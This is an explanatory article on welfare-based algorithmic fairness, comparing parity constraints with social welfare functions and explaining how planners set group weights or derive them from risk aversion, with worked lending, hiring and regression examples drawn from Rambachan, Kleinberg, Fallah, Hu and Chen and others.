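# Group welfare weights in algorithmic fairness: fixed in advance or derived from risk aversion

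## Background: judging an algorithm by the welfare it produces

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions distribute benefits and harms across a population, especially across groups such as races, sexes or income classes. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use algorithms that learn from past records to predict how a person will turn out, and then act on the prediction. Researchers disagree about what would make those actions fair. Much of the work in computer science compares statistics between groups, such as the share of applicants who get a loan. Welfare economics instead ranks policies by estimating how well off each person ends up and combining the results into one number. The rule for combining them, called a social welfare function, determines how much a gain to one person counts against a loss to another. A planner, meaning whoever chooses the algorithm's objective,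 can fix this in advance by giving each group a weight, or can choose only an attitude to risk and let the weights follow from how outcomes are distributed.

### A lending decision and its vocabulary

When a bank decides which applicants get a loan, it first makes a *prediction* for each one, using income, debts and repayment history to estimate the probability that the applicant will repay. It then applies a *decision rule* to the predictions, typically lending to applicants whose probability is above a cut-off. The bank can change either one without changing the other. For example, it can keep the same predictions and lower the cut-off, for everyone or for one group only.

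*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for somebody, and the same loan can have different utility for the bank and the borrower. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model a bank that profits from each repaid loan and loses money on each default, while the borrower's credit score rises with repayment and falls with default. Suppose, for illustration, that the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, while the borrower's score rises by 75 points or falls by 150. The bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 80 per cent, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. The borrower breaks even at two-thirds, since 2/3 × 75 = 1/3 × 150. An applicant with a 70 per cent chance of repaying would therefore gain on average from a loan, but the bank would refuse it.

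Machine learning usually works with *loss*, a measure of how badly a model serves a person. A common choice is squared error. If the model gave an applicant a 40 per cent chance of repaying and she repaid, her loss is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, assumes that loss is the harm the person suffers, or utility with the sign reversed. This is a strong assumption for squared error. An applicant who was given a 60 per cent chance and defaulted also has a loss of 0.36, though she may have received a loan and the first applicant may have been turned away. Rigobon accepts any other measure of harm, as long as the same one applies to everybody, and leaves each field of application to construct its own.

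A *group* is a set of people who share some characteristic. Below, p is a group's share of the population, U is its average utility and L is its average loss.

### Parity constraints and why they collide

In the usual computer-science approach, the designer looks for the most accurate algorithm that satisfies a parity constraint, which requires some statistic to be equal across groups. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, formalise this as maximising expected accuracy over all achievable algorithms, subject to one such constraint. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced two of the best-known parity constraints, equalised odds and the weaker equal opportunity.

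| Requirement | What it means for loans |
|---|---|
| Statistical (or demographic) parity | The bank lends to the same share of applicants in each group |
| Equal opportunity | Among people who would repay, the same share in each group gets a loan |
| Equalised odds | The same holds among people who would repay and, separately, among people who would default |
| Calibration within groups | Of the applicants with a score of 70 per cent, 70 per cent repay, in each group |

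All four sound reasonable, but in general no algorithm can meet them all. This conflict became a public controversy in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica found the tool had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that at any given score, the same fraction reoffended in both groups.

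Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the two demands are compatible only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the outcome is equally common in both. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that 80 per cent of group A would repay and 50 per cent of group B. A calibrated score must then average 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. Now require in addition that repayers have the same average score r in both groups, and defaulters the same average score d, which is a mild form of equalised odds. This gives

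0.8r + 0.2d = 0.8 and 0.5r + 0.5d = 0.5,

and the only solution is r = 1, d = 0. Every repayer must score 1 and every defaulter 0, which no real lender can manage. Settling for approximate equality does not get round the problem, because Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only where prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

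Dropping one of the three requirements doesn't help much either. Smola and Smola show that when base rates are unequal, no informative score short of a perfect one can satisfy any two of the following: both groups have the same distribution of scores; repayers have the same distribution in both groups, and so do defaulters; and both groups have the same repayment rate at any given score. A designer therefore has to choose among these measures, and the theorems give no reason to prefer one.

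A parity constraint can harm the people it is meant to protect. In the lending example, a bank that must lend to both groups at the same rate may have to lower the cut-off for the lower-scoring group below two-thirds, where each extra borrower ends up with a worse credit score on average. Liu and colleagues proved that equal lending rates and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Under a mild assumption, plain profit maximisation never lowers it. They also found that the constraint does damage in a narrower range of cases when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay.

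### Social welfare functions

The welfare approach begins with what happens to people. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, locate fairness in the planner's preferences and not in a further constraint on the algorithm. The most common form of social welfare function is a weighted sum,

W = Σ w·u,

where u is each person's utility and w the weight that the planner attaches to it. If everyone in a group has the same weight ψ, the sum (per head of population) becomes W = Σ ψ·p·U, taken over the groups.

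Hu and Chen (2019) point out in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that the weights can determine which policy a planner chooses. For example, a planner might have to choose between two lending policies that affect two groups of equal size. The first policy gives the groups average utilities of 6 and 2, and the second gives them 4 and 3. With equal weights, the planner picks the first policy because its overall average is 4, compared with 3.5 for the second. If the worse-off group's weight is more than twice the other group's, the planner picks the second policy.

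Weighting everyone equally gives the *utilitarian* objective, which is to maximise total utility or, in terms of loss, to minimise the average loss. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, observe that ordinary accuracy maximisation is a special case in which each person gets a utility of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and everyone has equal weight. A bank that maximises accuracy thus counts a defaulter it rightly refuses as just as well served as a repayer it rightly accepts, which is a value judgement even if nobody at the bank made it deliberately.

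The *Rawlsian* or minimax objective, after the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the loss of whoever is worst served. It puts all the weight on that person, and the weights are not fixed, because a change of policy can make someone else the worst served. The planner may also apply it to groups, minimising the largest group average L. Rigobon notes that this version is Rawlsian between groups but utilitarian within them, so it can miss a very badly served individual whose group does well on average. The familiar objections are that a utilitarian will accept any amount of inequality for a slightly higher total, and that a Rawlsian will accept any loss to the majority for a slight improvement for the worst off.

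Maximising welfare can conflict sharply with parity. Liang and Lu give the example of a hospital that knows only which of two equal-sized groups each patient belongs to. In one group 80 per cent of patients need treatment, in the other 20 per cent, and a patient's utility is 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. If the hospital treats everyone in the needier group and no one in the other, both groups have an average utility of 0.8. This violates equalised odds, which the hospital could satisfy only by treating the same share of each group. Treating half of each would lower both averages to 0.5, and treating everybody would make them 0.8 and 0.2. No common share lifts either group above 0.8. Liang and Lu prove that for any designer who follows a standard parity constraint and any who maximises welfare of the kind they study, there is some population on which the two choose differently.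 They agree on other populations, such as those where both groups need treatment equally often.

### The veil of ignorance and aversion to risk

One long-standing argument for why a planner should care about the spread of utilities, and not just their total, comes from a thought experiment. Rawls asked which principles people would agree on from behind a *veil of ignorance*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the parties as knowing general facts about psychology and economics, but not their own characteristics, their social circumstances or even their idea of a good life. Whatever they choose will be impartial, because nobody can tilt the rules in their own favour.

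The economist John Harsanyi used much the same device as Rawls and came to a different conclusion. *Original position arguments* (De Coninck and Van De Putte, 2024) sets out their disagreement. Both accepted the demand for impartiality, but they disagreed about how a rational person chooses under ignorance. Rawls held that the parties have no reasonable basis for assigning probabilities to the places they might occupy, so they should compare societies by the worst place in each. This leads to the difference principle, which requires inequalities to benefit the least advantaged. Harsanyi held that the parties should treat every place as equally likely and maximise expected utility, which amounts to maximising average utility. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he also argued that choosing by the worst case leads to absurd decisions.

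The "Rawlsian" objective in machine learning uses only part of Rawls's theory. His difference principle governs a society's basic institutions, and it applies only once equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity are in place. Rigobon acknowledges that his own version is much simplified, and that existing inequalities give reason to doubt that those conditions hold. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) had earlier used the veil to justify measuring an algorithm's fairness by social welfare.

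A range of positions lies between Harsanyi's average and Rawls's worst case, and Liang and Lu use an example that illustrates them. Two people will receive utilities of either (2, 2) or (1, 3), and a chooser behind the veil has an even chance of being either person. Both options sum to 4, so a utilitarian is indifferent. If the chooser instead averages the square roots of the utilities, (2, 2) scores √2 ≈ 1.41 and (1, 3) scores (1 + √3)/2 ≈ 1.37, so the chooser prefers (2, 2).

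The square root has this effect because it is *concave*, which means that each further unit of utility adds less than the one before. Going from 2 to 3 therefore adds less than going from 2 to 1 takes away. *Risk aversion* is this dislike of a spread of possible outcomes around the same average. We can measure it by finding the certain utility that the chooser considers as good as an even chance of 1 or 3.

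| Function φ applied to each utility u | Certain utility as good as an even chance of 1 or 3 |
|---|---|
| u (no risk aversion, utilitarian) | 2.00 |
| √u | 1.87 |
| −1/u | 1.50 |
| −1/u¹⁰ | 1.07 |
| Limit of ever higher powers (Rawlsian) | 1.00 |

A chooser who uses the square root would give up about 7 per cent of the average utility to remove the spread, and one who uses −1/u would give up a quarter. As the aversion to spread increases without limit, only the worst outcome matters. These functions apply to utilities, not money, so they add to any aversion to spread that the utilities already reflect. When the objective uses losses, the same attitude makes large losses count more than proportionally. Rigobon obtains this effect with an exponential function, and the parameter λ controls its strength.

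In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) start from a welfare function that includes group weights ψ and work out which algorithm a planner with those preferences would build. Rigobon contrasts his proposal with theirs, noting that his objective does not need group weights to be "given a priori" and relies instead on λ, the designer's risk aversion behind the veil of ignorance. A planner using ψ must name the groups and decide how much each one counts. With λ, the planner needs no group labels but must still decide how much average benefit to give up for the people the model serves worst.

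## A planner who sets the group weights first

Rambachan and colleagues study *screening decisions*, in which a planner has more applicants than she can accept and chooses among them by predicting how each will turn out. Examples include hiring, lending, bail and admission to a medical programme. If the planner's group weights are given, the algorithm she should build depends heavily on whether she may treat the two groups separately.

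### The model

Every applicant belongs to one of two groups, g, and has a list of observed characteristics, w, such as education and work history. The planner cares about an *outcome of interest*, such as how productive the applicant would be in the job. Past records contain only a *measured outcome*, such as a supervisor's reviews, which may differ from true productivity, and the gap may be larger in one group than in the other.

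Let θ(g,w) be the average outcome of interest among people in group g with characteristics w, and let P(g,w) be their share of the population. The planner chooses t(g,w), the fraction of them that she admits, and she has room for only a fraction C of the population. Within that limit she maximises

W = Σ ψ_g · θ(g,w) · t(g,w) · P(g,w),

adding up over every combination of group and characteristics. In an appendix, Rambachan and colleagues derive this formula from individual utilities, taking the outcome of interest to be the difference that admission makes to a person's utility. Read in this way, it is the weighted sum Σ ψ·p·U again, with U as the average gain that admissions bring to a group. People whom the planner turns away add nothing, since their utility stays where it was.

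Rambachan and colleagues call one of the two groups disadvantaged. They take the weights as given and suggest only that a planner might give this group the higher weight because its members start out worse off.

### Ranking applicants and setting the cut-offs

Suppose for the moment that the planner knows θ for everyone. Each place she fills adds ψ × θ to welfare, so she lines up the applicants by that product and admits from the top until the places run out. If this happens at the value τ, an applicant gets in when ψ_g · θ(g,w) > τ, or equivalently when

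θ(g,w) > τ/ψ_g.

Each group therefore has its own cut-off, and the group with the larger weight has the lower one. Within a group everyone has the same weight, so the ranking of applicants depends only on θ.

In practice the planner has to estimate θ, and Proposition 1 in the paper covers this case. The planner starts with beliefs about how characteristics, measured outcomes and true outcomes are related, updates them on the training records, and uses the resulting estimate in place of θ. The rule keeps the same form. The proof allows the groups to differ in their base rates, in their characteristics and in how well the records measure them. It also extends to weights that depend on something besides group, such as income, and the cut-offs then vary with income too.

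As an example, take two groups of equal size. In each, the predicted benefit from admission is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there is room for half of all applicants. With equal weights the cut-off is 0.5 for everyone. If the planner raises the disadvantaged group's weight to 1.5, the cut-offs become τ and τ/1.5, and the shares above them have to average one half:

½(1 − τ) + ½(1 − τ/1.5) = ½.

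This gives τ = 0.6, so the cut-offs are 0.6 for the advantaged group and 0.4 for the disadvantaged group. The table adds two larger weights for comparison. Average benefit is per applicant, and applicants who are turned away count as zero.

| ψ for the disadvantaged group | Cut-offs (advantaged, disadvantaged) | Admission rates | Average benefit by group | Average benefit overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
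| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 50%, 50% | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1.5 | 0.60, 0.40 | 40%, 60% | 0.320, 0.420 | 0.370 |
| 2 | 0.67, 0.33 | 33%, 67% | 0.278, 0.444 | 0.361 |
| 4 | 0.80, 0.20 | 20%, 80% | 0.180, 0.480 | 0.330 |

With a weight of 1.5, a tenth of each group moves in or out of the programme, and the overall average falls by little more than 1 per cent. The loss is small because the first swaps replace an applicant whose benefit is just above 0.5 with one whose benefit is just below. Later swaps lose more as the cut-offs move apart. The planner stops when the next swap would replace a benefit of 0.6 with one of 0.4, since 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The weight is thus the highest ratio of benefit lost to benefit gained that she will accept. The overall loss depends on how many applicants lie close to the cut-offs, so other distributions would give other figures.

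### Equity irrelevance

The weights affect the cut-offs but not the predictions, a result Rambachan and colleagues call *equity irrelevance*. A planner who cares a great deal about the disadvantaged group and a planner who is indifferent to distribution would train the same predictive model and differ only in how they used its output. In slides from November 2020, Rambachan and colleagues therefore advised against withholding group membership or any other characteristic from the model, and against adding fairness constraints to training. The usual approach in computer science, by contrast, builds a parity constraint into training.

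The argument rests on the fact that more information never takes an option away from a planner who controls the decision, whatever her weights are. Suppose the planner in the example discards the model and knows only which group each applicant belongs to. Everyone then has an expected benefit of 0.5, so with weights of 1 and 1.5 she gives every place to the disadvantaged group. That group's average rises from 0.42 to 0.5, but the other group gets nothing, and weighted welfare per applicant falls from 0.475 to 0.375. She could have made the same allocation with the model, by setting the cut-off at 0 for the disadvantaged group and 1 for the other, but the model gave her a better option.

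*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that a separate cut-off for each group is also optimal for decision-makers who trade expected utility against a separate fairness score. Under certain conditions, however, the cut-off is an upper limit, and the decision-maker accepts people below it and refuses those above. A planner with positive weights would never do this, because a higher predicted benefit always counts in an applicant's favour.

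### Learning from biased records

By Proposition 2, the planner learns nothing from biased records only if she believes that the measured outcome is unrelated to the outcome of interest. Otherwise, throwing the records away, which is many people's first reaction, would lose information. Even if supervisors gave their worst reviews to their best workers, a planner who knew this could infer that the workers with the worst reviews were the best.

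Under Proposition 3, a planner with a large data set can train any model whose predictions converge on the true average of the *measured* outcome, and then convert them into predictions of the outcome she cares about. In their shorter paper, Rambachan and colleagues discuss an algorithm that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. It predicted what patients would cost rather than how sick they were, which produced large racial disparities in enrolment. Suppose a planner believes that patients in one group cost 25 per cent less than equally sick patients in the other. She would leave the cost model as it is, treat a predicted cost of $6,000 in that group as equivalent to $8,000 in the other, and then apply her cut-offs.

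The weak point is the source of the 25 per cent correction. The planner cannot learn how cost relates to health from cost records alone, however many she collects, so she must rely on her prior beliefs or on other evidence. Rambachan and colleagues ask in the slides whether a planner can reasonably be expected to hold such beliefs for every combination of characteristics. They also ask what would change if she distrusted her beliefs and guarded against the worst plausible case, and whether that might justify some fairness criteria after all. They leave both questions open.

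The model also requires the training records to be a random sample of the population, which in practice they often aren't. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge has released that defendant. If judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard, the Black defendants they release will be lower-risk than the white ones, and an algorithm trained on those cases will score Black defendants more favourably. Rambachan and colleagues cite a result by Rambachan and Jonathan Roth that under fairly general conditions, the more the judges discriminate, the more the resulting algorithm favours the group they discriminated against. The algorithm's bias can therefore be the reverse of the judges' bias, contrary to the common phrase "bias in, bias out". The predictions are still distorted, though, and Propositions 1 to 3 do not deal with this.

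### Regulating firms that build their own algorithms

Usually a private firm builds the algorithm, and it may not share the planner's aims. In the second half of their longer paper, Rambachan and colleagues make the planner a regulator who oversees many firms. Some firms value the output of both groups equally, while others discriminate by valuing the disadvantaged group's output less. The regulator doesn't know which firms discriminate or which characteristics predict productivity. She can only stop firms from using particular characteristics.

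Banning the use of group membership gives a discriminating firm a reason to look for proxies, such as neighbourhood. Suppose graduates produce 0.8 on average and non-graduates 0.6, wherever they live. In neighbourhood A, 90 per cent of graduates and of non-graduates belong to the disadvantaged group, and in neighbourhood B, 20 per cent do. If a firm cannot see an applicant's group and counts disadvantaged workers' output at half its value, it values a graduate from A at 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.44. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a planner who counts disadvantaged workers' output double.

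| Applicant | Predicted output | Value to the discriminating firm | Value to a planner with ψ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate from B | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Graduate from A | 0.8 | 0.44 | 1.52 |
| Non-graduate from B | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Non-graduate from A | 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.14 |

The firm prefers non-graduates from B to graduates from A, although neighbourhood does not affect output. It could not do this if the regulator let it use only the degree. If 30 per cent of graduates and 60 per cent of non-graduates are disadvantaged, the firm would then value graduates at 0.68 and non-graduates at 0.42, and rank them as a fair-minded firm would.

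The regulator would like to let firms use an applicant's degree and forbid them to use the neighbourhood, but she doesn't know which of these predicts output. Allowing more characteristics improves the firms' predictions but also gives discriminating firms more proxies. Rambachan and colleagues prove that when people make the decisions, some discrimination remains even under the best available rule, provided that discriminating firms would want to reorder some applicants. One rule has to cover firms with different ideas about what matters, so it is too loose for some of them.

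Algorithms can change this, because a firm can hand over its training data, its training procedure and its decision rule. Rambachan and colleagues call this an *algorithmic audit*. The regulator can then see which characteristics predict output, and in the model her best policy is to let firms use all of them. Firms facing the same facts then rank applicants identically, and discrimination falls to zero. Disclosing only the decision rule is not enough, because the regulator would see that a firm used neighbourhood but not whether neighbourhood predicts output.

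The abstract sums up this policy as disclosure with no other restriction on training. The formal result is narrower. Under Proposition 9 the regulator still bans group membership, and each firm may use the characteristics that predict the outcome but not the rest. The proof also needs several assumptions:

- The regulator weights the groups equally. Her only concern for equity is to stop discrimination, an assumption that Rambachan and colleagues themselves call strong. A planner with ψ = 1.5 would not be satisfied, because the audited firms select on predicted output alone.
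- Once a firm has taken the predictive characteristics into account, the groups do not differ in average output, and characteristics that go with lower output are more common in the disadvantaged group.
- Nobody can reconstruct group membership exactly from the other characteristics. If firms could, a ban on using it would achieve nothing.
- Firms comply in good faith, and an audit reveals the true relationship between characteristics and outcome, with no error from limited data.

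Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume throughout the paper that society agrees on which outcome matters and that firms want the same one. The hospital algorithm is a difficult case for them. They suggest that hospitals and insurers may have wanted to predict cost, while society cares about health. An audit would then find that the algorithm predicts cost accurately, which is little help to a regulator who objects to the choice of cost as the outcome. Group weights cannot settle this either, because they apply only after somebody has chosen the outcome.

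Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, come to a different view of banning group membership, because the firm in their model only wants to maximise accuracy and has no wish to discriminate. The regulator also cares about the gap between the two groups' error rates, and she can withhold an input or blur it with noise. Liang and colleagues call the inputs *group-balanced* if each group's own best algorithm makes fewer errors for that group than for the other. When inputs are group-balanced, excluding group membership leaves every regulator worse off, however she balances accuracy against equality. Excluding any other input that matters for the decision also makes every regulator worse off if the algorithm may use group membership, but if it may not, some regulators may do best to exclude another input, such as test scores in college admissions. Whether to ban group membership therefore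 depends a good deal on what the regulator thinks firms are trying to do.

### When the planner may not use group membership

Equity irrelevance requires a separate cut-off for each group, which the law may forbid. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, point out that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions based on race or sex. A bank with different cut-offs for men and women would presumably violate the act.

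A planner who has to treat everyone with the same characteristics alike can no longer apply the weight after ranking people within their group. She has to rank them all on a single score, and the best score is

Σ ψ_g · θ(g,w) · P(g|w),

where P(g|w) is the probability that someone with characteristics w belongs to group g. The formula is the one that Rambachan and colleagues use for firms under a ban on group membership, with the planner's weights in place of the firm's. It equals the expected value of ψ × outcome for a person with those characteristics. To estimate it directly, the planner would multiply each outcome in the training records by the weight of that person's group and train the model to predict the product. A different ψ would then produce a different model.

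In the last column of the table above, a planner with ψ = 2 puts non-graduates from A ahead of graduates from B. The non-graduates produce less, but most of them belong to the group she wants to help. She uses neighbourhood as a proxy, as the discriminating firm does, but in the opposite direction. She could keep the weight out of training by building one unweighted model of output and another of group membership, then applying the weight when she combines them, but the final score would be the same and would still depend on ψ.

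### One predictor for two groups

The weight also enters training when the planner cares about the accuracy of the predictions themselves and a single model has to serve everybody. This is the problem that Fallah and colleagues study, for two groups that they call red and blue. They note that the common reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules out separate predictive models for different groups. The planner chooses one model to minimise

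ψ · L_red + (1 − ψ) · L_blue.

Here ψ applies to a group's average loss, not to each member's loss, so it already includes the group's size. If 90 per cent of the population is red, every person counts equally when ψ = 0.9. When ψ = 0.5, the two groups count equally, so each blue person counts nine times as much as each red person.

A model with a single characteristic shows what the weight does. Suppose the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of the characteristic in the red group and by 2 in the blue group, and that the average squared value of the characteristic is 1 for red and 4 for blue. If the common model has slope b, the avoidable part of the loss is (b − 1)² for red and 4(b − 2)² for blue. The best common slope is

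b = [ψ · 1 · 1 + (1 − ψ) · 4 · 2] / [ψ · 1 + (1 − ψ) · 4].

With ψ = 0.5 this gives a slope of 1.8, and the avoidable losses are 0.64 for red and 0.16 for blue. With ψ = 0.8 the slope is 1.5, and the losses are 0.25 for red and 1 for blue. The planner's values now determine the model's coefficients. If she were allowed to use group membership, she would give red a slope of 1 and blue a slope of 2 for any ψ strictly between 0 and 1, so equity irrelevance would hold again.

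Equal weights do not produce the midpoint of 1.5, because blue applicants have larger values of the characteristic, so the same error in the slope causes them a larger loss. Raising the weight on the worse-served group does not always bring the groups closer together. Increasing ψ from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the common slope past about 1.67, where the avoidable losses are equal, and leaves blue worse served than red.

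### The cost of limited data

The planner must estimate the common slope from a finite number of records. Suppose ψ = 0.5 and sampling error moves the estimate from 1.8 to 1.85. The red group's loss rises by 0.083 and the blue group's falls by 0.070, yet the planner's objective worsens by only 0.006. In general, a small change in the model at the planner's optimum has opposite first-order effects on the two groups, which cancel out once she applies the weights. Her objective therefore worsens only with the square of the error, while each group's loss changes roughly in proportion to the error. Fallah and colleagues prove, in a simple version of their model, that with large samples either group has close to an even chance of gaining from the error. A planner who checks only the weighted total could easily miss a substantial transfer from one group to the other.

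Fallah and colleagues measured the distortion in simulations by comparing the fitted model's losses with those of the best models under different weights. The best model with the closest losses usually had a different weight from the one they had aimed for. Its ψ was higher than intended when the target was low and lower when the target was high, so limited data moved the result towards a compromise between the groups.

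The best way to limit these errors depends on what the planner already knows. A lender that knows the characteristics of all its applicants but the repayment outcomes of only a few should estimate the two groups' coefficients separately and combine them using the known spread of the characteristics. Fallah and colleagues prove that no other method has a lower worst-case error, and that the expected error does not grow with the difference between the groups' coefficients. If the lender must estimate the spread as well, it should fit one weighted regression to all the data. This comes within a constant factor of the best possible worst-case error, but it adds an error that grows with the square of the difference between the groups' coefficients. In an appendix, Fallah and colleagues find similar effects in logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes such as default.

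The same distinction governs whose records to collect. Suppose the characteristics are spread equally in every direction within each group, and the lender knows how widely. Then the best ratio of red to blue records is approximately

n_red / n_blue = (ψ · σ_red · ρ_red) / ((1 − ψ) · σ_blue · ρ_blue),

where σ measures how unpredictable a group's outcomes are and ρ how widely its characteristics vary. If the groups are alike in both respects, a planner with ψ = 0.75 should collect three red records for every blue one. In one simulation the formula put the best red share at 73 per cent, and the share that actually did best was 71 per cent. If the lender does not know the spread and the groups' coefficients differ greatly, it should collect nearly equal numbers, even when ψ strongly favours one group. Equal numbers still don't guarantee equal harm from estimation error, because the same error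 in the common model does more damage in a group whose characteristics vary more.

The planner can also choose ψ after comparing the fitted models, because Fallah and colleagues' bound on the estimation error holds for all weights at once. The bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many records from each group.

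A group's weight and its share of the sample are therefore separate choices. The weight expresses how much the planner cares about the group's losses, and the sample share determines how much she knows about the group. She can collect extra blue records to improve her estimates without giving blue people more weight, as long as she applies ψ to the group averages. Ordinary training ties the two together. A developer who minimises the average loss over 900 red records and 100 blue ones is in effect using ψ = 0.9, whatever the groups' shares of the population. If the developer adds 800 blue records and retrains the same way, ψ falls to 0.5, although nobody has decided that blue people should count for more.

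## What a group weight expresses, and how it can be read from decisions

A planner who gives the disadvantaged group a weight of 1.5 will lower its cut-off. She may have chosen that weight because she believes the group's members have a stronger claim to help, start out worse off, or gain more than her data show, or because she measured their utility in larger units. The admissions are the same in every case because they depend only on ψ × θ, the product of the weight and the predicted benefit. Her reason determines when she should change the weight, but an outsider who sees only the admissions can't tell which reason she had.

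### Reasons for a higher weight

If the planner thinks society owes the group redress for past injustice, she will value a unit of benefit to one of its members more than the same unit to somebody else, even if the two are equally well off today. Data on present utilities could not show that she is wrong, though a moral argument might.

Rambachan and colleagues suggest a worse starting position as a reason to give a group more weight, and this reason depends on facts about utility. It has to enter through ψ because their welfare function adds up the gains from admission, and a person's starting level is the same under every policy. Suppose the planner values the square root of each person's utility, and that the disadvantaged group starts at 1 and the other group at 4. The slope of √u is 0.5 at 1 and 0.25 at 4, so for small gains she acts as if ψ were 2. But if admission adds 5 units, it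 takes people from 1 to 6 or from 4 to 9. The square root then rises by 1.45 for the disadvantaged group and by 1 for the other, so the correct weight is 1.45. A planner with this reason needs to know how large the benefits are before she sets ψ, and she should revise it when the starting points change.

The weight can also correct for discrimination that the model leaves out. Suppose the planner judges a training programme by its graduates' wages, and employers pay disadvantaged graduates 20 per cent less than equally productive colleagues. If she cares about productivity rather than wages, she needs ψ = 1.25 to undo the discount, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and this weight expresses no preference for the group. It would be clearer to correct the predicted outcome and leave ψ at 1, as with the hospital patients whose costs understated how ill they were. Other people could then check the 20 per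 cent against wage data and debate the weight separately. If she leaves the correction in ψ and employers stop discriminating, the weight of 1.25 will favour disadvantaged graduates even though she never intended it to.

### Weights and units of utility

Utility has no natural unit. Suppose admission brings a member of group A 2 units of utility and a member of group B 3 units, and both groups have a weight of 1. If we measure group B's utility in units half the size, the same benefit becomes 6 units, and a weight of 0.5 keeps its weighted value at 3. Doubling a group's utility numbers and halving its weight therefore leaves the ranking of policies, and so every decision, unchanged. Saying that group B has half the weight of group A means nothing until people agree on how to compare a unit of utility in one group with a unit in the other.

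Economists often attach weights to money to avoid using units of utility. In tax theory, a social marginal welfare weight is the value society places on giving a particular person one more unit of money. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva, 2016) proposes specifying these weights directly, so that they can express common ideas of fairness without being tied to anyone's utility. Rambachan and colleagues also call their ψ a generalised social welfare weight, but they attach it to the outcome of interest, such as productivity or loan repayment.

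A weight on money combines how much the money helps a person with how much the planner cares about that person. Suppose 100 pesos bring a poor person 3 units of utility and a rich person 1. Weighting their utility equally then means giving the poor person's money three times the weight of the rich person's, while equal weights on money imply that the rich person's utility counts three times as much. A promise to weight everybody equally is therefore ambiguous unless the planner specifies whether the weights apply to money or utility.

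Even when everyone agrees on the scale, equal weights are still a value judgement. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that equal weights make people count according to their utility, so help goes to whoever gains most from it, however well off that person already is. Their example is a school that predicts which pupils will pass an exam if they receive extra help. If the school maximises the number of passes, which it might regard as neutral, it counts each pass as 1. Suppose passing is worth 4 units of utility to a pupil who needs the certificate to find work and 1 unit to a pupil who already has a job waiting in the family business. Each unit of the first pupil's utility then gets a quarter of the weight given to each unit of the second's.

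Rosenfeld and Xu extend the argument to uses in which people benefit from accurate predictions, such as medical diagnosis. They argue that accuracy itself is the scarce resource in these cases, and that the choice of model determines who receives correct predictions.

### From decisions back to weights

A planner normally starts with weights and works out the best decisions under them. The *inverse problem* is to find the weights that would make a given set of decisions the best choice. Economists have used this approach to infer the redistributive preferences behind income taxes, and *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* applies it to classifiers.

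The derivation is simplest for something that the planner can divide finely, such as hours of tuition. Let m_i be person i's *marginal benefit*, meaning the utility that this person would gain from a little more. If the planner moves a small amount δ from person j to person i, weighted welfare changes by

(w_i · m_i − w_j · m_j) · δ.

If the bracket were positive, she would make the transfer, and if it were negative, she would make the opposite one. At her best allocation it must be zero for every two people who receive some of the good. The product w · m then has the same value k for all of them, and

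w_i = k / m_i.

Suppose another hour of tuition would give one pupil 2 units of utility and a second pupil 5, and the school sees no reason to move an hour between them. Its allocation is optimal only if the first pupil has 2.5 times the second's weight. If we measured the second pupil's utility in units half as large, the gain would be 10 and the ratio would be 5. Calculating the ratio therefore requires an agreed scale for utility. Hu and Chen supply one by assuming that everybody has the same utility function.

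Most algorithmic decisions are yes or no, so Hu and Chen keep the formula but replace m with the whole gain from a positive decision. If everyone's weight is k divided by their gain, a positive decision adds k to welfare no matter who receives it. These weights make the decisions optimal, but only in a weak sense, since selecting the same number of people at random would add just as much welfare.

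Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, derive limits on the weights instead. Let c be the cost of treating one person, in units of weighted welfare. A planner who treats someone must think that weight × benefit is at least c, and a planner who refuses must think that it is at most c. Hence

- for a person she treats, w ≥ c / benefit;
- for a person she refuses, w ≤ c / benefit.

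The weight is exactly c / benefit only if she leaves the decision to chance, which she would do only when indifferent.

We learn the most about weights from decisions that favour the person who would gain less. Suppose c = 1 and a programme treats Ana, who would gain 0.5, but refuses Ben, who would gain 0.8. Ana's weight must be at least 2 and Ben's at most 1.25, so hers is at least 1.6 times his. If the programme had treated Ben and refused Ana, we would have learned much less, because both weights could be 1.5, Ben's could be a hundred times Ana's, or Ana's could be 50% larger than Ben's.

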